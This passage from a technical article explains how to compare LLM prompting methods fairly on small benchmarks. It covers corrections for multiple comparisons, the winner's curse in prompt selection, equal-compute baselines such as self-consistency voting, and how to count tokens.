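The reply is weaker when the only evidence for a large effect is the small benchmark. With the 8-to-1 split, the team can say that critique-and-revise was more accurate than a single chain, but it would need several hundred more questions to tell whether the advantage is closer to 5 points or 14.

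## Naming a winner among many methods

A team that compares seven new methods with one baseline runs seven tests, each with up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent and none of the methods differs from the baseline, the chance of at least one false positive can reach 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. This chance is called the family-wise error rate.

Tests on shared questions are correlated, which somewhat lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If the baseline happens to do badly on these questions, every rival looks better, so false positives tend to occur together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally accurate models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with the 26% expected if the tests were independent.

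### How far chance lifts the top score

Suppose eight methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and answer 50 questions each. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or 6.5 points. If the errors are independent, they resemble eight draws from a bell curve, the largest of which is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore on average about 1.42 × 6.5 = 9.2 points too high, so the winner typically scores about 79%.

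If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each error's variance is common to all eight methods. The common part shifts all the scores equally and averages to zero, so it doesn't inflate the top score. The other half is specific to each method and has a standard deviation of √0.5 × 6.5 = 4.6 points. The inflation is then 1.42 × 4.6 = 6.5 points.

| Equally accurate methods, 50 questions | Inflation of the top score, independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
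|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 6.7 points | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 9.2 points | 6.5 points |
| 16 | 11.4 points | 8.1 points |

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, after auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same item and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it the most. The curse also affects comparisons with a baseline. If the single chain of thought is 70% accurate too, the best of eight new methods will score 6.5 points higher than it on average, even with errors correlated at 0.5.

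Part of the winner's lead is real when the true accuracies differ. Under the formula in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), if the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, equal to that of the method-specific noise, the winner scores about 9.2 points above the average method, and half of that lead is real. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so using 5,000 questions would reduce an inflation of 6.5 points to 0.65. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) concludes that the bias is mainly a small-sample problem and becomes negligible once one model has a clear lead.

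### Four corrections on one set of p-values

Suppose a team tests four methods against a single chain and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.026 and 0.040, all below 0.05. A correction replaces each with an adjusted p-value, which the team can compare with 0.05 while keeping the family-wise error rate at about 5%.

Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. It is strict, but valid however the tests are correlated. Šidák uses the exact formula for independent tests, which is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ for four tests, and gives nearly the same values.

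Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, the next by two and the last by one. An adjusted p-value cannot be lower than the one before it, so here the last rises from 0.040 to 0.052. Like Bonferroni, Holm's method is valid under any correlation between the tests. It also detects every difference that Bonferroni does, and sometimes more, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for p-values.

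Romano-Wolf takes the correlation into account, but it needs the question-level results. A program takes bootstrap resamples of the questions, keeping all the methods' results on a question together. It shifts the resampled differences so that they average zero, as they would if the methods were equally accurate, then measures them in standard errors and records the largest in each resample. The adjusted p-value of the strongest observed result is the share of resamples in which the largest difference is at least as big as the observed one. The program then removes that comparison and repeats the calculation for the other three, and so on.

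| p-value (invented) | Bonferroni | Šidák | Holm | Romano-Wolf, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 0.014 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 0.026 | 0.104 | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.052 | 0.048 |

The last column assumes normally distributed differences with a correlation of 0.5, the value that results when four equally noisy and equally correlated methods share one baseline. Bonferroni and Šidák leave one significant result, Holm leaves two and Romano-Wolf leaves all four. The corrections usually disagree less than this, but three of the p-values here lie very close to a threshold.

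For comparisons on shared questions, Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf if there are at least 30 questions, because it is unstable with fewer. In small samples from real benchmark results, its family-wise error rate was 7.8% with 10 questions and 2.5% with 30. With 15 to 29 questions, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm for comparing all pairs of methods. It uses the fact that some combinations are impossible. For example, if methods A and B differ, method C can't be equal to both. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer's procedure if any method has fewer than five right or fewer than five wrong answers, which on 50 questions means a score of 46 or more, or 4 or less.

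For right-or-wrong scores, the choice of correction matters less than these rules suggest. Arawjo measured how often each correction found the truly best method significantly different from every other. In the small samples from real benchmarks, Shaffer did so 15.1% of the time, Romano-Wolf 14.3%, Holm 13.4% and Bonferroni 12.0%. Holm is therefore a reasonable default for a team that has only the p-values. All four rates are low, so fewer than 100 questions will seldom be enough to identify a single best method.

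Confidence intervals also need a correction if readers will pick out the most impressive one. For benchmarks with fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of m intervals a confidence level of 0.95^(1/m). With three intervals, each gets a level of 98.3%, and the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.39. In Arawjo's simulations with 3 to 20 methods, all the intervals contained their true differences at once at least 95% of the time on average at every sample size. In the worst single setting, they did so 89.7% of the time.

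### Which comparisons belong together

In Mirzaei's results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, a single chain of thought at temperature 0 scored 61.3%, which was 5.7 points above its equal-compute baseline, one chain at temperature 0.7. The 95% interval on the difference, +0.4 to +11.1 points, excluded zero. But Mirzaei tested seven methods in that setting, and after Holm correction the difference was not significant at the 5% level (adjusted p = 0.204). This was the second-smallest of the seven p-values, which Holm's method multiplies by six, so the uncorrected value was about 0.034.

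Mirzaei also compared the two temperatures directly in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The 5.7-point gain was the largest difference, and the others were +3.2, +1.9, −1.1, −1.2 and −1.5 points. Temperature 0 could still have a real advantage in that one setting, but a paper that reported only the 5.7-point gain would have presented a probable fluke as a finding.

The family is the set of tests covered by a correction for multiple comparisons, and the result can depend heavily on its size. Mirzaei found 10 of 36 comparisons significant when correcting within each combination of model and benchmark, but only two when correcting across all 36. Chandrahas argues that the family should include every comparison a team made, even those it doesn't report. A reanalysis of nine models' published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions corrected for all 36 pairs of models and found that three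 of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Without the correction, those three gaps would have had p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03.

The right family of comparisons to correct for depends on the claim. A team that says a method beats the baseline on one benchmark should correct for all the methods it tried there. If it searches the whole table for its headline result, it should correct for every comparison in the table. A single comparison needs no correction if the team named it as its main question before running anything. Where the choice is debatable, a team can report both versions, as Mirzaei does.

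In the invented example, the 8-to-1 split between critique-and-revise and the single chain gave a p-value of 0.039, which is significant if this was the only planned comparison. If the team compared all three pairs of methods and reported the best, Holm's correction raises the p-value to 0.117 (assuming 0.039 is the smallest of the three), and the Šidák interval on the 14-point difference runs from −1.1 to +28.0 points.

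Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, show how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter in a small prompt comparison. They tested seven prompts on eight abstracts with six models and scored the summaries on several measures. Of the results that were significant by either uncorrected bootstrap intervals or Holm-corrected tests, 30% were significant only by the bootstrap intervals. Some of that gap may arise because the bootstrap is unreliable in small samples. The researchers discussed only results that were significant by both methods.

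### Selection that no table shows

A correction covers only the comparisons that someone counted. Most prompting methods go through several versions before publication that differ in wording, number of rounds or temperature. If the team scores these versions on the test questions and keeps the best, the winner's curse applies even though the paper shows only one method. Under the assumptions above, the best of eight equally good wordings of critique-and-revise would appear to beat a single wording of the baseline by 6.5 points on 50 questions. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares the practice to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until it gives a significant result, and cites the criticism that authors often leave out the number and history of their unsuccessful prompts.

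Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much selection inflates a winner's score in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions, and tested the final instruction on 600 other questions. When they used 16 questions for selection, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those than on the other 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

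They found the same problem in GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt based on its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. The next table shows GEPA's results with 16 validation questions.

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' queries) | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
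| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine their published gains. The figures show what a team would conclude if it treated the validation score as its result. Letting the optimiser learn from the test questions is even worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it didn't.

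Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results has a similar effect. A worthless method has at most a 2.5% chance of a significant win on any one benchmark, but up to a 12% chance of at least one across five. Researchers can also choose smaller details of the evaluation after seeing the results. Zhu and colleagues found that using a different version of the AIME questions changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and that reordering the options or moving the correct answer in GPQA Diamond usually changed scores by more than 5 points.

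The choice of which questions to count can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Some answers in Mirzaei's MATH-500 runs hit the length limit before they reached a result. With Qwen2.5-3B, plan-and-solve beat its baseline by 4.9 points on all 150 questions, with an adjusted p-value of 0.279. On the 101 questions where every method gave a readable answer, it won by 8.5 points, with a p-value of 0.018. Either analysis is defensible, so a team that saw both could pick the one it preferred. Mirzaei reports both and treats a difference that appears in only one of them as suggestive.

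A team also raises its chance of a false positive if it tests after each batch of questions and stops at the first significant result. Testing five times at equal intervals raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14% for a normally distributed test statistic. The team should fix the number of questions beforehand or use a sequential test, which is designed for repeated testing.

### Held-out questions, fixed settings and fresh runs

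The most reliable remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) selected a prompt on 24 tasks, then compared it with the original on 500 tasks about other topics. The average score on the 500 tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a clear gain, though smaller than on the 24 tasks.

The selection set also has to be large enough to choose well. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each scored 16 out of 24 on the development questions but differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 held-out questions.

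If a team splits a 50-question benchmark, choosing a method on 25 questions and scoring it on the other 25, the standard error of the final score rises by 41%. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes using the questions more fully by splitting them many times. The team first develops its candidates on other questions and fixes the list. A program then repeatedly splits the benchmark, chooses on one part and scores on the other, and averages the results. New questions are better if the team can get them. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of their runs on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains.

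Fixing the settings in advance avoids the problem without any extra questions. Mirzaei did this for the number of rounds, copies and samples, and acknowledges that doing so may understate what each method could achieve with tuning. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers who use models to label data publicly register their prompt and settings, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards. They therefore can't have tuned the settings to that model's answers.

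Rerunning the winner on the same questions takes the least effort, but it only partly solves the problem. Sampling new answers removes the luck that came from random variation in the first run, but the winner keeps any advantage from wordings or settings that happen to suit these questions. The team should rerun the baseline as well and report the new scores instead of averaging them with the old ones.

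### Tied groups, and choosing one anyway

On a small benchmark, the most accurate summary is often a group of leading methods that can't be separated using the data. Arawjo's software prints such groups as rank bands. A simple way to form the top group is to test the highest-scoring method against each of the others, correcting for all pairwise comparisons, and include every method that isn't significantly worse.

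Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. The leader was 1.3 points ahead of the next model, about one standard error, so we can tell that some of the models differ but not which is best.

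Tied groups can overlap, because method A may tie with B, and B with C, even though A is significantly better than C. As with any non-significant result, a tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

A practitioner can deploy only one method, and so has to pick a winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates choosing an option from estimating how good it is. Choosing the option with the highest estimate should usually lose little compared with the best possible choice, even though that estimate is too high. In the earlier calculation with eight methods of varying accuracy, the winner scored 9.2 points above the average method but was really 4.6 points better, so choosing it was sensible but expecting a gain of 9.2 points would have been a mistake.

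Waiting for significance can be harmful. Hu and Tang tried accepting a new instruction only if it was significantly better by McNemar's test. On TREC, the final instructions were 7.4 and 12.3 points less accurate for their two models than when they accepted any instruction that scored higher. But most of the first rewrites on TREC were real improvements, which favors the looser rule. When another model started from an instruction that was already good, accepting any instruction that scored higher on 16 questions produced a reported gain of 12.5 points but a real loss of 2.2.

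A practitioner choosing from a tied group can therefore take the top scorer if the methods cost the same and none is already in use. If one method is much cheaper or already in use, a lead of a few questions out of 50 is a weak reason to choose another method over it.

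## Counting tokens and building a baseline of equal cost

In the invented example, critique-and-revise got seven more questions right than a single chain of thought, but it generated five times as much text. Extra text alone can raise accuracy. Mirzaei measured this effect with models of three sizes, comparing a single chain with a majority vote over 16 chains on the same 150 questions from each benchmark.

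| Model | Benchmark | One chain (generated tokens) | Vote over 16 chains (generated tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 70.1% (297) | 80.9% (4,749) | 10.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 44.1% (540) | 55.8% (8,636) | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 84.4% (300) | 89.0% (4,799) | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 55.7% (550) | 69.3% (8,803) | 13.6 points |
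| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 90.1% (285) | 93.4% (4,560) | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 67.9% (536) | 74.4% (8,578) | 6.5 points |

A gain over a single chain is therefore weak evidence that a method's idea works. On MATH-500, debate among three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.0%, 8.3 points above a single chain at the same temperature. But the debate generated almost nine times as many tokens, and a majority vote with as many tokens as the debate scored 66.4%, so extra sampling could account for the whole gain.

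*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made this argument earlier and proposed that a method should count as effective only if it beats a baseline with the same budget. To apply this rule, a team has to choose a unit of compute, measure how much each method actually used, and build a baseline that used the same amount.

### Units of compute

The choice of unit can change how many chains the baseline gets. Suppose each question in the invented example is 100 tokens long and critique-and-revise makes three calls, for a 300-token draft, a 600-token critique and a 600-token revision. In each call the model reads the question and everything written so far, so it reads 100, 400 and then 1,000 tokens, ignoring the short instructions. For the vote, the model reads the question five times, which is 500 tokens.

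| Unit (invented data) | Critique-and-revise | Vote over five chains | Chains that cost as much as critique-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Generated tokens | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5 |
| Total tokens | 3,000 | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| Price, if a generated token costs as much as five input tokens | 9,000 | 8,000 | 5.6 |
| Tokens written one after another | 1,500 | about 300 | no limit, with enough hardware |

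The number of calls is easy to plan in advance, but it doesn't reflect how long the replies are. Generated tokens include everything the model writes, whether or not the user sees it. Mirzaei counts generated tokens because this measure depends least on how a company runs the model. It also leaves out the tokens the model reads, so it understates the compute used by methods that reread their own drafts.

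Total tokens include the input as well as the generated tokens. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with a majority vote on five tasks, using 23 small open models. In the debate, three copies of a model wrote nine replies over three rounds, while the vote used nine independent chains. On average across the tasks, debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote but used 3.42 times as many total tokens, because each copy took the others' answers as input in every round. Even with equal numbers of replies, generated tokens differed on individual tasks. Debate generated 0.84 times as many as the vote on GSM8K and 1.26 times as many on a task that asked for short biographies.

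Debate uses more tokens when each debating copy of a model reads more of the others' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared ten debating copies with ten copies that each revised their answers alone before a vote. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the debaters wrote 4% more tokens but read five times as many, so they used 18,240 tokens in total, compared with 5,396 for the copies that worked alone. When each debater read two other answers instead of nine, the debaters' total fell to 8,251.

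Counting input tokens can also change the measured size of an effect. In best-of-N, the input to the last call includes all eight candidate solutions. Mirzaei reconstructed the prompts and found that best-of-N used 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per generated token, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for the vote. Best-of-N generates about as many tokens as eight chains, but its total token count matches that of 13 to 16 chains. Switching to total tokens widened its deficit from 7.7 to 9.1 points for the smallest model on GSM8K, and from 14.1 to 16.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was not significant by either count.

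The price of a question is:

price = input tokens × input price + generated tokens × output price

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many companies charged the same for input and output tokens. Where output costs more, the price ratio between two methods lies between their ratios of generated and total tokens. The debate among ten copies generates 1.04 times as many tokens as solitary revision and uses 3.4 times as many in total. If output cost five times as much as input, the debate would cost 1.9 times as much as solitary revision.

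Discounts also affect the price. Some companies let a user request several samples from one prompt and charge for the prompt once. Many also offer caching, a lower price for the opening of a prompt that they have recently processed. A vote benefits from caching because all its prompts are identical. Critique-and-revise benefits if each call repeats the earlier conversation word for word, but in every round debaters read new text from the other copies, which the discount doesn't cover. Since prices and discounts change, a paper should report input and generated tokens separately so that readers can apply their own prices.

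Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, depends on which calls can run at once. The chains in a vote can run in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest, but a critique can't start until the draft is finished. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests on a workstation with two consumer graphics cards, an average job took 20 minutes with debate and 12 with the vote. They timed whole batches of questions on one machine, so these figures are a poor guide to how long one user would wait elsewhere.

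Token counts are comparable only within one model, because a larger model does more computation per token. On GSM8K, one chain from Mirzaei's 3-billion-parameter model was more accurate than a vote over 16 chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Requested budgets and actual use

Two methods with the same token limit can use different numbers of tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna let a single copy of each model write up to ten times as many tokens as usual and told it to work carefully and check its answer. Every model stopped before the limit, using only 2.0 to 4.9 times as many tokens in total as an ordinary single pass. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, this baseline used 630 tokens, a small fraction of what debate used. A win for such a baseline is stronger evidence because it used less compute, but a loss doesn't show that debate is better at equal compute.

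Tran and Kiela gave all their systems the same limit on reasoning tokens, but acknowledge that they did not make the systems use all of it. The next table shows the average number of reasoning tokens used per question on MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000.

| System | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini-2.5-Flash, as reported by Google |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1,462 | 1,687 |
| Sequence of steps | 1,811 | 1,681 |
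| Debate | 4,465 | 4,390 |
| Several independent answers and a judge | 6,230 | 4,363 |
| Parallel workers with different roles | 5,785 | 5,147 |

The single model used as little as a quarter of what some rivals used. This strengthens the paper's conclusion where the single model won or tied. But where a rival won at a high limit, extra reasoning could explain the win.

Hidden reasoning makes actual token use harder to measure. Google's documentation calls the Gemini budget a guide, not a strict limit. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 tokens for a single Gemini-2.5-Flash, Google reported 1,687, but the visible reasoning averaged 251 words, which they estimate at 359 tokens. Google may show only a summary of the reasoning but charge for all of it, which is a more likely explanation for the gap than theirs, that the reported count is inflated. In that case, the reported count is the better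 measure of cost, and counting the visible text would miss most of the reasoning.

Token limits can also lower accuracy, and they can affect one method more than another. Ferreira and colleagues at first found debate 3.2 points ahead of the vote on GPQA Diamond. Their software had failed to recognise eight reasoning models and limited them to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 40,960. Many of the vote's chains ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, while debaters could finish sooner by building on the other copies' answers. At the full limit, debate was 0.6 points behind, with an interval from −2.2 to +1.0. The comparison was still unequal, because debate generated a median of only 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote. On other tasks a limit hurt debate instead. Long debate transcripts exceeded the amount of text a model could read, and the final answers came back empty. Fixing this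 reduced debate's average deficit from 1.8 points to 0.1.

Failed calls can distort a comparison in the same way if a team drops them. In Mirzaei's first run of best-of-N, 151 requests failed because the eight solutions were too long to fit in one prompt. For the smallest model on MATH-500, only 78 of the 150 questions ran successfully. These were the easier ones, since a single chain got 67.9% of them right, compared with 47.3% of all 150. Mirzaei raised the limit and reran the missing questions.

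Some methods use more or fewer tokens depending on the model's output. In Mirzaei's experiments, Reflexion never retried with the smallest model because that model never labelled its own answer wrong. Reflexion therefore used 323 tokens per question on GSM8K, only slightly more than the 292 used by a single chain, and its score can't be used to tell whether reflection helps. With the 3-billion-parameter model, Reflexion retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions.

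For every call, a team should record the input tokens, the generated tokens including hidden reasoning, and whether the reply hit a limit. A method's token use is the total across its calls for each question, averaged over all questions, including those it got wrong. If a method has optional steps, the team should also report how often they ran.

### Building the accuracy-cost curve

Self-consistency makes a convenient equal-cost baseline because a team can choose the number of chains. Running a separate vote for every method's cost would be wasteful, so Mirzaei builds all the votes from one pool of chains:

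1. Sample 16 chains for every question at a temperature of 0.7, and store each chain's final answer and length.
2. Choose a vote size, such as four. Draw four different chains at random from a question's 16, take the majority answer, check whether it is right, and add up the four lengths. Repeat this 200 times and average the results.
3. Do the same for votes of 1, 2, 3, 6, 8, 12 and 16 chains. Averaging over all questions gives one accuracy and one cost for each size. Plotted together, these points form the accuracy-cost curve.
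4. Run the method under test on the same questions and measure its average tokens per question.
5. Find the two vote sizes whose costs lie on either side of the method's cost, and draw a straight line between their points. The height of the line at the method's cost is the baseline's accuracy.
6. Subtract the baseline's score from the method's score on each question. Resample the questions 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the average differences as the confidence interval.

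For example, Self-Refine used 1,436 tokens per GSM8K question with Qwen2.5-3B. Four chains used about 1,200 tokens and six used about 1,800, so Self-Refine's count is 39% of the way from four chains to six. The baseline's accuracy is therefore 61% of the four-chain accuracy plus 39% of the six-chain accuracy, or 88.1%. Self-Refine scored 83.3%. The difference, calculated from unrounded accuracies, is −4.7 points, with an interval from −8.5 to −1.3.

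Reusing the pool is valid because the chains are independent, so four chains drawn at random from 16 have the same distribution as four new ones. The 200 random draws add a little noise, but repeating the analysis with other draws changed Mirzaei's differences by at most 0.36 points. The pool must be large enough to match the compute of the most compute-intensive method, because the curve has no data beyond its last point. That point is also the least precise, because a pool of 16 contains only one set of 16 chains.

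The baseline's score on each question is an average over many votes, so a team with 50 questions should use the paired standard error for averaged scores instead of McNemar's test or the bootstrap. A team testing only one method can skip the curve and run a single vote that uses about as much compute as the method. This gives one right-or-wrong result per question. If the method's compute falls between two vote sizes, the team can report results for both.

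### Biases in the comparison

Interpolation slightly favours the method under test. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens, so a straight line between two of its points lies a little below it. But the line corresponds to a real procedure. A team that used four chains on a random 61% of questions and six on the rest would, on average, match the interpolated accuracy and token count.

A difference in temperature can favour either the method or the baseline. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine, Reflexion and plan-and-solve at temperature 0 and the vote at 0.7. That difference alone changed a single chain's accuracy by up to 5.7 points, so it could explain part of a method's advantage or deficit. Running the method at the baseline's temperature removes the problem. Otherwise, the team should publish how single chains compare at the two temperatures, as Mirzaei does.

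Mirzaei ran each method once and warns that the intervals are lower bounds on the uncertainty, because they come from resampling questions and not from repeated runs. This warning is somewhat too strong, because differences between questions already include answer noise if the answers to different questions are independent, as the variance formula for a single run shows. A single run does leave out variation from anything that affects all the questions together, such as the wording of the critique prompt.

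A limit on the length of each reply can favour voting. Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens cut off at least 10% of the answers from single-answer methods on MATH-500, whereas a vote can still succeed if some of its chains finish. This is a real advantage of voting, but its size depends on the limit. A team should therefore check whether the result holds with a higher limit.

### Why voting helps and when it fails

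Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain has a probability p of being right. A vote over five chains is right if at least three of them are, which has probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

This gives 0.68 for p = 0.60 and 0.32 for p = 0.40. Voting selects the more probable answer more often than a single sample does, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Chance that one chain is right | 3 chains | 5 chains | 9 chains | 15 chains |
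|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

Odd numbers of chains are more efficient here. If ties are broken at random, four chains are exactly as accurate as three, and two are no better than one.

The gain on a whole benchmark depends on how p varies between questions. If a single chain had a 64% chance of getting each question right, five votes would raise accuracy to 75%, close to the 76% in the invented example. If it always got the same 64% of questions right and the rest wrong, voting would change nothing. If half the questions have p = 0.60 and half have p = 0.40, the gains on the first half cancel the losses on the second.

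With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. Suppose a chain is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each with a probability of 10%. Taking five votes then raises accuracy from 40% to about 60%. If every wrong chain gave the same answer, five votes would instead lower accuracy to 32%. Voting therefore suits mathematics problems, where different mistakes often lead to different numbers, but it lowers accuracy when the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time.

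As the number of chains grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Wang and colleagues point out that this happens faster on questions where p is further from 0.5, which is why the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens.

The chains also have to be independent. If every chain copied the first, a vote would be no better than one chain. Debaters read one another's answers and partly copy them. When Wang and colleagues ran a debate among six copies of GPT-3.5, the variety of answers fell with each round. Later rounds therefore add less new evidence to the final vote than the same number of fresh chains would.

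### Baselines for tasks without a vote

Majority voting isn't possible for summaries or essays, and Mirzaei notes that self-criticism may do better on such tasks, partly because it doesn't have to compete with voting, its strongest competitor. One substitute for voting is to have the model write several independent drafts and choose one, with the choosing step included in the token count.

For biographies of computer scientists, Ferreira and colleagues used a different substitute. They pooled the claims from nine independent biographies of each person and measured the share of checkable claims that a panel of AI judges found to be supported. Pooling reduces the effect of an unusually bad draft and is a reasonable way to measure how accurate independent drafts are. But it doesn't produce a finished biography, so it can't be used in place of debate.

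Longer reasoning is a more practical baseline, since it produces one answer and works on any task, but the model may not use the extra tokens. Tran and Kiela asked a single model to identify ambiguities in the question, propose interpretations and choose between them before answering. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the instruction raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's reported reasoning from 1,687 to 3,000 tokens and its accuracy from 33.8% to 36.9%. Qwen3-30B-A3B used slightly fewer tokens with the same instruction, and its accuracy fell from 27.1% to 24.8%.

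Bertalanič and Fortuna also had mixed results with their larger output limit. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 25.6% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 24.7% to 18.7% for Ministral-3-8B. They also changed the prompt, so the extra length may not fully explain either change. A team that uses longer reasoning as its baseline should try more than one instruction and measure how many tokens each one produces.

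Another kind of control keeps a method's structure but removes its central idea. Bertalanič and Fortuna had some copies revise their answers alone, using the same revision prompt as the debaters but without seeing other copies' answers. In another condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. These controls help separate the effect of the other copies' arguments from the effects of a second attempt and a longer prompt. They don't replace an equal-compute baseline, because both used fewer total tokens than debate and neither shows how well a simple vote would do with the same number of tokens as debate.

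### The invented example at equal cost

Critique-and-revise beat the five-chain vote by one question when both methods generated 1,500 tokens per question. Using the discordant counts of five and four from the earlier comparison, the difference is +2 points, with a confidence interval from −10.6 to +14.4.

Even if the gain over a single chain is significant, the team can't credit the critique with all 14 points, because the vote gained 12 points with the same number of generated tokens and no critique. The interval is also too wide to show that the critique is useless. With 18% of questions discordant, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,500 questions.

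If the team counted total tokens, it would have to compare critique-and-revise with a vote over seven or eight chains instead of five. By that count, the five-chain vote uses too few tokens to be a fair baseline, and even if critique-and-revise clearly beat it, the extra input could explain the win.

### Users who want speed or accuracy at any price

Some users would object that equal cost is the wrong test. A company with a few very valuable questions may want the highest accuracy and hardly care whether it pays for 1,500 tokens or 15,000. Someone waiting for a reply may care about response time instead of token count.

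For the first user, the right comparison is between the best accuracy each method can reach. Voting can also use more compute, so a method that beats a vote over five chains may still lose to a vote over 50. But the accuracy of voting eventually levels off, and a method that finds answers the model rarely reaches in a single chain could exceed that level. Wang and colleagues found such a case in the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, voting levelled off early, while Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes partial solutions and decides which to pursue, reached a much higher accuracy but used a lot of compute. With GPT-3.5, Tree of Thoughts did worse than voting.

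The vote usually has lower latency, unless the user's hardware can run only one chain at a time. A claim about speed needs a separate measurement in seconds, reported with the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests.

No single baseline suits all these users, so it is best to publish the whole curve of accuracy against tokens used. A user with a fixed token limit can compare the methods at that limit, while another can look up how many tokens a vote needs to match a given method. The curve also shows when extra tokens add little accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, Mirzaei's 7-billion-parameter model gained only 3.3 points from 16 times as many tokens.

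The method under test should have a curve as well, with points for different numbers of rounds or drafts. Ferreira and colleagues varied the number of rounds in debates among three different models. Average accuracy was 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two and 87.0% after five. A paper that tested only five rounds would have made debate seem to need two and a half times as many replies as it did to reach about 87%.

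The baseline's curve takes fairly little compute to produce. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, Mirzaei's pool of 16 chains used about half as many generated tokens as the seven tested methods combined.

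## What comparisons at equal cost have found

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared seven methods, including self-consistency, under a cap of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency sampled 20 chains. Debate used six copies over three rounds, which takes 18 calls, and Reflexion made up to ten attempts with nine reflections between them. On five sets of questions about mathematics, common sense and facts from Wikipedia, self-consistency usually gave the highest accuracy for the compute it used. On HotPotQA, though, it only matched debate and Reflexion and lost to a vote over plan-and-solve chains. The clearest exception was the Game of 24, where Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4 beat voting by a wide margin.

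According to Mirzaei, this study used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no confidence intervals or significance tests. Mirzaei estimates that a 95% interval for a difference on 100 questions would be about ±3 to ±8 points, so chance could explain some of the wins.

### Seven methods against repeated sampling

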